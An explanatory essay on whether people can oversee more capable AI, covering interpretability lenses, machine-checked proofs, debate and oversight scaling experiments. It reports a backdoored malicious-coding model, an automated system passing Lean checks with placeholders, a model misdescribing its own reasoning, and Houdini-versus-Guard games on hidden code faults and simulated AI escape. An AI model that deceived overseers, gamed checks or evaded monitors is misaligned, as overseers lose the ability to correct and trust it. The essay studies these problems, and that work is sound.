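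A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a small change to this list at one layer would affect the list at the last layer, from which the model produces its next token. Because the effect varies from one text to another, they averaged it over a thousand of them:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

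Here *h*(layer) is the model's state at the layer they are examining, *h*(final) is its state at the last layer for the same token or a later one, and the fraction is the rate at which the final state changes with the earlier one. They can then multiply any state from that layer by *J* and convert the result into a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce. They call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such rates.

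For example, the researchers gave a model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that also needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on two larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

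This partly explains how a system works. Sometimes the lens also reveals something about a model's aims. In a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". Outsiders have begun to check the method. According to the cover note to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on a model whose parameters are public.

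### The other nine-tenths

The patterns that the lens can read account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in a model's activity, meaning how much its numbers vary from case to case. This doesn't mean that the other 90 per cent of the model's computation is unexplained, because some small patterns have a large effect on its output. When the researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into a readable and an unreadable part, the readable part made up only about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Yet swapping just that part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

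For other tasks, the readable part hardly matters. The researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic, Claude still interacted normally when researchers stopped it from using the readable patterns, but it lost its higher-order abilities.

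In an earlier Anthropic study, published in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps by which Claude reached particular answers. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one successful case, they found that Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When they asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with people, who also give invented accounts of how they made a choice. So even a system that explains itself when asked may be unable to do so accurately.

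The lens has a more basic limitation as a way to find machine concepts that people cannot form. It describes every state in words from the model's vocabulary, and works best for concepts with one-token names. If a model had an "alien concept", the lens might show a jumble of words or nothing useful. Gurnee and colleagues find some lists of words they cannot interpret, and don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a short name, or something meaningful that they have failed to recognise.

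A convincing example of an alien concept would be an isolated pattern that reliably helped a model give correct answers, but that researchers could not explain despite long effort and better tools. Even then, someone might explain it later. If better methods steadily showed that such patterns represented familiar ideas, this would be evidence against alien concepts in those models, though not in every possible mind.

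In the test with the 50 questions, the swaps worked more often on the larger models, Sonnet and Opus, than on Haiku. One would expect the opposite if more capable systems were always harder to understand. But the larger models may just use intermediate steps more consistently. All three models also come from the same company and learned from human writing, so they might be easier for people to understand than an equally capable mind with a different origin.

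## What oversight requires humans to understand

Finding two whole numbers that multiply to make 13,717,421 is laborious. Someone who tried dividing it by each prime number in turn would fail 503 times before reaching 3,607. But if a friend suggests 3,607 × 3,803, she can confirm the answer with pencil and paper in a few minutes, however the friend found it.

If every task were like this, people could oversee a far more capable mind by checking its results and rejecting the bad ones. They would not have to imagine being that mind, simulate it or explain how it works. When an overseer can't check a result before it takes effect, she has to either predict what the system will do, which usually requires knowing its aims, or follow its plan well enough to see what could go wrong.

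### Proofs that nobody has followed

Checking is most thorough in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 families of results that an unreleased model had produced. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and many of the proofs came with Lean versions.

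Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reported in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though repairs are normal in new mathematics. Errors could also spread from one paper to another. One 62-page paper by the model contains an argument that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. The argument depends on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed.

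Later that month OpenAI announced a proof meant to show that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, makes sense as rigorous mathematics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists examined the Lean version, about a million lines of code, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. But they also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

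Mathematicians have accepted proofs too long for one person to understand before, such as the classification of the finite simple groups, but at least one person had understood each part of that proof. Experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof even though there may have been parts that nobody had understood.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that the theorem is the one people wanted. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the fourth public statement by the five physicists, says the hard question is whether the theorem is the right one. The formal theorem OpenAI first gave the physicists was slightly too weak to establish that it described Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They could write those tests only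 because they already understood what a Yang–Mills theory has to be.

Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, still objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He pointed out that the official problem statement excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties, and argued that OpenAI had produced a proof of the excluded kind. Running Lean again cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about what counts as a solution.

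The comparison is easier when the formal statement is short. Another paper in the October release concerns the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that the paper's formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition from Lean's library, which leaves little room for a mismatch. An expert can compare those nine lines with the original claim, however long the proof is.

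A formal proof can also contain assumptions that a hurried reader would miss. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalize the argument in the proof-checking software Lean. In one, an automated system filled a gap with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. In the other, the team finished by assuming the two deepest results instead of proving them. Closing such gaps takes a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports that one full Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The written proof was much shorter, at 18 pages, because it could cite a deep result that had to be proved from scratch in Lean.

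Even a complete Lean proof of the right theorem is weak evidence that the proof people read is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, a bad proof of the fact that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might conclude that the original proof was correct.

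They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma limits the size of a function *N*⁻¹*F* and its derivatives in terms of another function, *F*:

paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖*F*‖ₘ is the largest value that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *m* reaches, and *C* and *K* are numbers that don't depend on *F*. The Lean version needs control of one more derivative, so it proves less than the paper claims. In another place, the Lean version and the paper differ in both the formula and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code is no evidence that the written proof is right, though they don't say the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found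 two different proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that the task is harder than the halting problem. This limit concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't stop a person from comparing a particular theorem with its translation. But comparing an entire written proof with a million lines of code may take longer than reading the proof.

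### Who is able to check

Park, a mathematician, argues that machines can supply a proof, which is a product, without supplying understanding, which is a capacity. Nine mathematicians confirmed the Erdős disproof on the day OpenAI announced it, but they had to simplify and improve the argument before others in the field could build on it. Park makes the same point about interpretability. Researchers who took apart a small network trained on arithmetic could tell that it was using Fourier analysis, a way of breaking patterns into waves, because they already knew the technique.

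Park worries that the United States is losing people with this training. George Washington University, for example, admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives another reason for people to understand the October results. He has no doubt that mathematicians who grasped the new ideas in all 372 could use them to do new things, some of them practical. He adds that this matters less to anyone who is happy for AI to understand and apply the ideas as well.

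These are good reasons to keep training mathematicians, but they don't show that an overseer must understand every proof. The Yang–Mills physicists did useful work by understanding the question. That is easier than understanding every proof, but it still requires years of study, and people could lose the ability if they stopped doing mathematics themselves.

Park proposes extending machine checking beyond mathematics. An AI system advising on military logistics, for example, would have to state the decisive claims in a form a computer can check. Independent auditors could then test those claims without relying on the system's own justification. Park acknowledges that a valid proof can still rest on false premises, serve the wrong objective or answer a badly framed question. Software might prove that a convoy will arrive by noon if a bridge is open, but someone would still have to check that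 the bridge is open.

### Debate

Most questions outside mathematics have no proof to check. Researchers on scalable oversight, which means methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable systems, try to make such questions easier to judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate. Two AI systems give different answers to a question, then take turns making short statements for their own side or against the other. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. The three researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

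An argument with the 13 levels imagined earlier, in which each claim rests on seven simpler ones, would be far too long to read. But a debater who thinks the conclusion is false can pick out the supporting claim he disputes, then one of the seven claims beneath it, and so on. After 13 choices, the judge has to decide only whether a single simple claim is true.

Irving and his colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A judge with limited time who hears from one system can settle problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. Finding the factors of 13,717,421 is one such problem. If two perfect debaters argue in front of the same judge, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely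 long time. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Board games show why a second debater helps. No single line of play can prove that White has a forced win, because Black might have replied differently. But if one perfect debater plays White and the other plays Black, the judge only has to see whether White wins.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The debaters must play perfectly and not collude, and the judge must get the last simple claim right. The honest debater must also find the flaw in a false argument, which in the 2018 version could require an astronomically long calculation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed versions in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more.

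A dishonest debater can still present a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and his colleagues addressed this with a version of debate in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. This version works only if the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

Debate has had some success with human judges. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models that had read a story argued about it in front of people who had not. The judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for people who had neither the story nor a debate. But these judges lacked only the text and already had every concept they needed to understand it, so the experiment didn't test whether debate would help with a concept that the judge could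 not form.

### Four games with a widening gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard", and gave the players Elo ratings like those in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

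*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A model with a 400-point lead there should win about ten votes out of eleven. The table gives the estimated success of oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
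|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but judges would be right half the time by guessing. More encouragingly, on one set of questions, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, capability made little difference for judges or debaters.

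The researchers calculated all four figures from lines fitted to the results, so the figures are not scores from actual games at that gap. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis barely won half their games against the weakest Guards. More capable models wrote working faults more often but were no better at disguising them. In Wargames, the AI only acted out an escape, which is very different from carrying one out. A third model told the story and decided whether the AI had escaped.

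The estimates allow for oversight in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next, and every stage has to succeed. More stages helped in some games, but when the Houdini had the advantage at equal ability, a single stage was usually best. Repetition adds another problem. If each round of oversight has a probability *p* of failing permanently, and rounds come at intervals of *τ*, the chance of still being in control falls to a half after

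*t* = *τ* × log(½) / log(1 − *p*)

With one round a year, this is about six and a half years if *p* is 10 per cent and 69 years if it is 1 per cent.

A larger gap doesn't always help the Houdini. Engels and colleagues also tested a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then brings the total to 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose, and once models had found this strategy, greater general ability gave them no further advantage. Similarly, a careful person can multiply two proposed factors of 13,717,421 and detect a wrong pair, however capable the mind that proposed them. The estimates for the four games assume that no such plateau exists, so they may be too pessimistic about tasks that people can already do perfectly. How much this matters for oversight depends on how much of an overseer's work can consist of such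 tasks.

### Results with no quick test

Some results don't have a quick test like multiplication. For example, a program might take a 64-bit number and give the right output for every input except one. At a million tests a second, trying every input would take more than 580,000 years. Someone who can read the program might notice the exception in minutes, so in this case explaining how the program works can be easier than checking what it does. A formal proof could cover every input at once, but only if someone has first specified exactly what the program should do.

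Even when a result is easy to see, it can come too late for checking it to be useful. Suppose an AI proposes altering the gut bacteria of newborn babies to prevent dementia. People could count the cases of dementia 80 years later, but by then they would have treated several generations. They would have to judge the plan in advance from animal trials and an explanation of how it was meant to work. Debate might expose mistakes in that explanation, but it could not provide evidence of the treatment's effects over 80 years.

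An overseer also cannot observe a system's aims directly. One system might behave well because its aims match its overseers', and another because it expects them to switch it off if it misbehaves. Their results would look the same as long as the overseers could check them. A long record of good results is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once checking stops.

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and overseers can search it for signs of hidden aims or deception. This is useful only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Models can misdescribe their own work, as Claude did when it said it had carried the one, though it had added the two numbers another way. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Interpretability tools provide other evidence, but so far they explain only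 part of what happens inside a model.

### Willing servants

Even if people overcame all these problems and had a perfectly obedient superintelligence, they would still face the difficulty that Conitzer raised, of lacking the concepts to say what they want. In his seven stories about humans who serve ants, each way of giving instructions goes wrong:

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
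| Only jobs that ants recognise | Nobody investigates the disease that is killing the colonies |
| Anything that satisfies their urge to kill anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study in their spare time, but act only as before | They identify the fungus that causes the disease and do nothing about it |
| Study freely, but only pass on information | They can tell ants where food is, but cannot explain infection |
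| Act on what they learn, but only in ways ants recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not make an antifungal drug |
| Anything that leaves ant hills unchanged | They expand across the galaxy to protect ants who can never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council guesses, and sends some ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

Conitzer judges each arrangement by the ants' own concepts, because people who hope to control AI usually expect to decide in their own terms what matters. Several of the stories resemble real proposals for AI. The humans who may only pass on information are like an AI that just answers questions, and the council is like an AI that tries to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. The council's members want to give some ants the chance to travel so fast that time passes more slowly for them, which would let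 them watch other colonies develop at high speed. But the ants have no opinion about this, and they might have to become something other than ants to form one.

He also rules out improving the overseers' brains, so Deutsch's answer, that people could add whatever hardware they lacked, is not available.

The natural reply is that people, unlike ants, can ask for explanations. Conitzer considers a version of this in which AI ends up only somewhat ahead of us, perhaps understanding every subject as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. With enough effort and help, people could then contribute usefully to decisions. He accepts that people can still learn a great deal, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond them. He suggests quantum physics may be near the limit, since people still have little intuitive grasp of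 it after a century.

The example is not very persuasive. Few patients find quantum physics intuitive, but they can still decide whether to have an MRI scan, which depends on it. They need to know what the scan could reveal and whether it might harm them. Similarly, overseers only need to understand how a plan would affect the things they care about. Ants that could not grasp the idea of an anteater farm would still have good reason to object if somebody could tell them it would get more ants eaten.

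This reply works best when an unfamiliar plan has familiar consequences, and less well for the ants on the spaceship. But people sometimes develop new concepts for new choices. Once machines could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, doctors and lawmakers had to decide what counted as death, and most countries eventually accepted some version of brain death. They managed this because they could learn the medical facts and argue about them for years.

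The harder problem with explanations is trust. A system that summarises a plan for its overseers chooses what to leave out, and they may not know enough to ask about what is missing. A second system with a reason to point out omissions could help, which is much of the appeal of debate. In Conitzer's stories the humans obey the ants, so the ants could get an honest summary if they were able to understand one. People dealing with a real superintelligence would also have to establish that it was honest.

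Conitzer thinks research on less extreme kinds of AI may still be valuable. A system far better than people at engineering, but worse at other things, could accidentally release a deadly organism. Preventing that would not require communicating across a gap like the one between humans and ants.

He thinks the answer for a gap that large may depend on whether there are objective facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, and people could feel safer leaving decisions to it. But he asks whether people would accept the outcome if the right thing were to let humanity die out and fill the universe with lizards.

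### What to do about minds that people cannot check

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence. Not building one avoids the problem of overseeing it, and the case for this is strongest if a single failure would be permanent. Supporters need only argue that people don't yet know how to control such a mind and might not get a second attempt. They don't have to show that it would be incomprehensible. People would forgo any benefits that only such a mind could provide. Governments would also have to agree on where to stop, although nobody can say in advance how capable a system must be before people can no longer oversee it.

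A more permissive policy would let people build powerful systems but allow them to act only on results they can check. Park's proposal for machine-checkable claims moves toward this policy, and Park also wants public institutions to have their own access to AI models, so that the people judging the claims don't depend on the companies. This policy doesn't rely on the system being honest. But it could prevent useful actions, just as the ants' rule against unfamiliar actions kept the humans from making an antifungal drug. The more useful the unchecked results looked, the harder it would be to keep refusing them. Checking may also fall behind the production of new results. OpenAI's model took about three hours of computing to produce each of its October results, and more than half of them arrived without a complete machine-checked proof.

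The remaining option is to use AI to help oversee AI, through debate or a chain of increasingly capable models. This could let people check much more, as it already does in mathematics, where AI systems write many of the Lean proofs. But Conitzer points out that an AI short of superintelligence might know little more than we do about what a superintelligence could do. The success rates estimated by Engels and colleagues are also too low to rely on such a chain when failure would be permanent.

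People could combine these policies according to how much harm a mistake would do. OpenAI withdrew three of its proofs within days, and the main harm was that some mathematicians lost time. It is reasonable to publish results of that kind before people understand them. Nobody could withdraw an organism after releasing it, so people should wait to release one until they can follow the reasons for thinking it safe.
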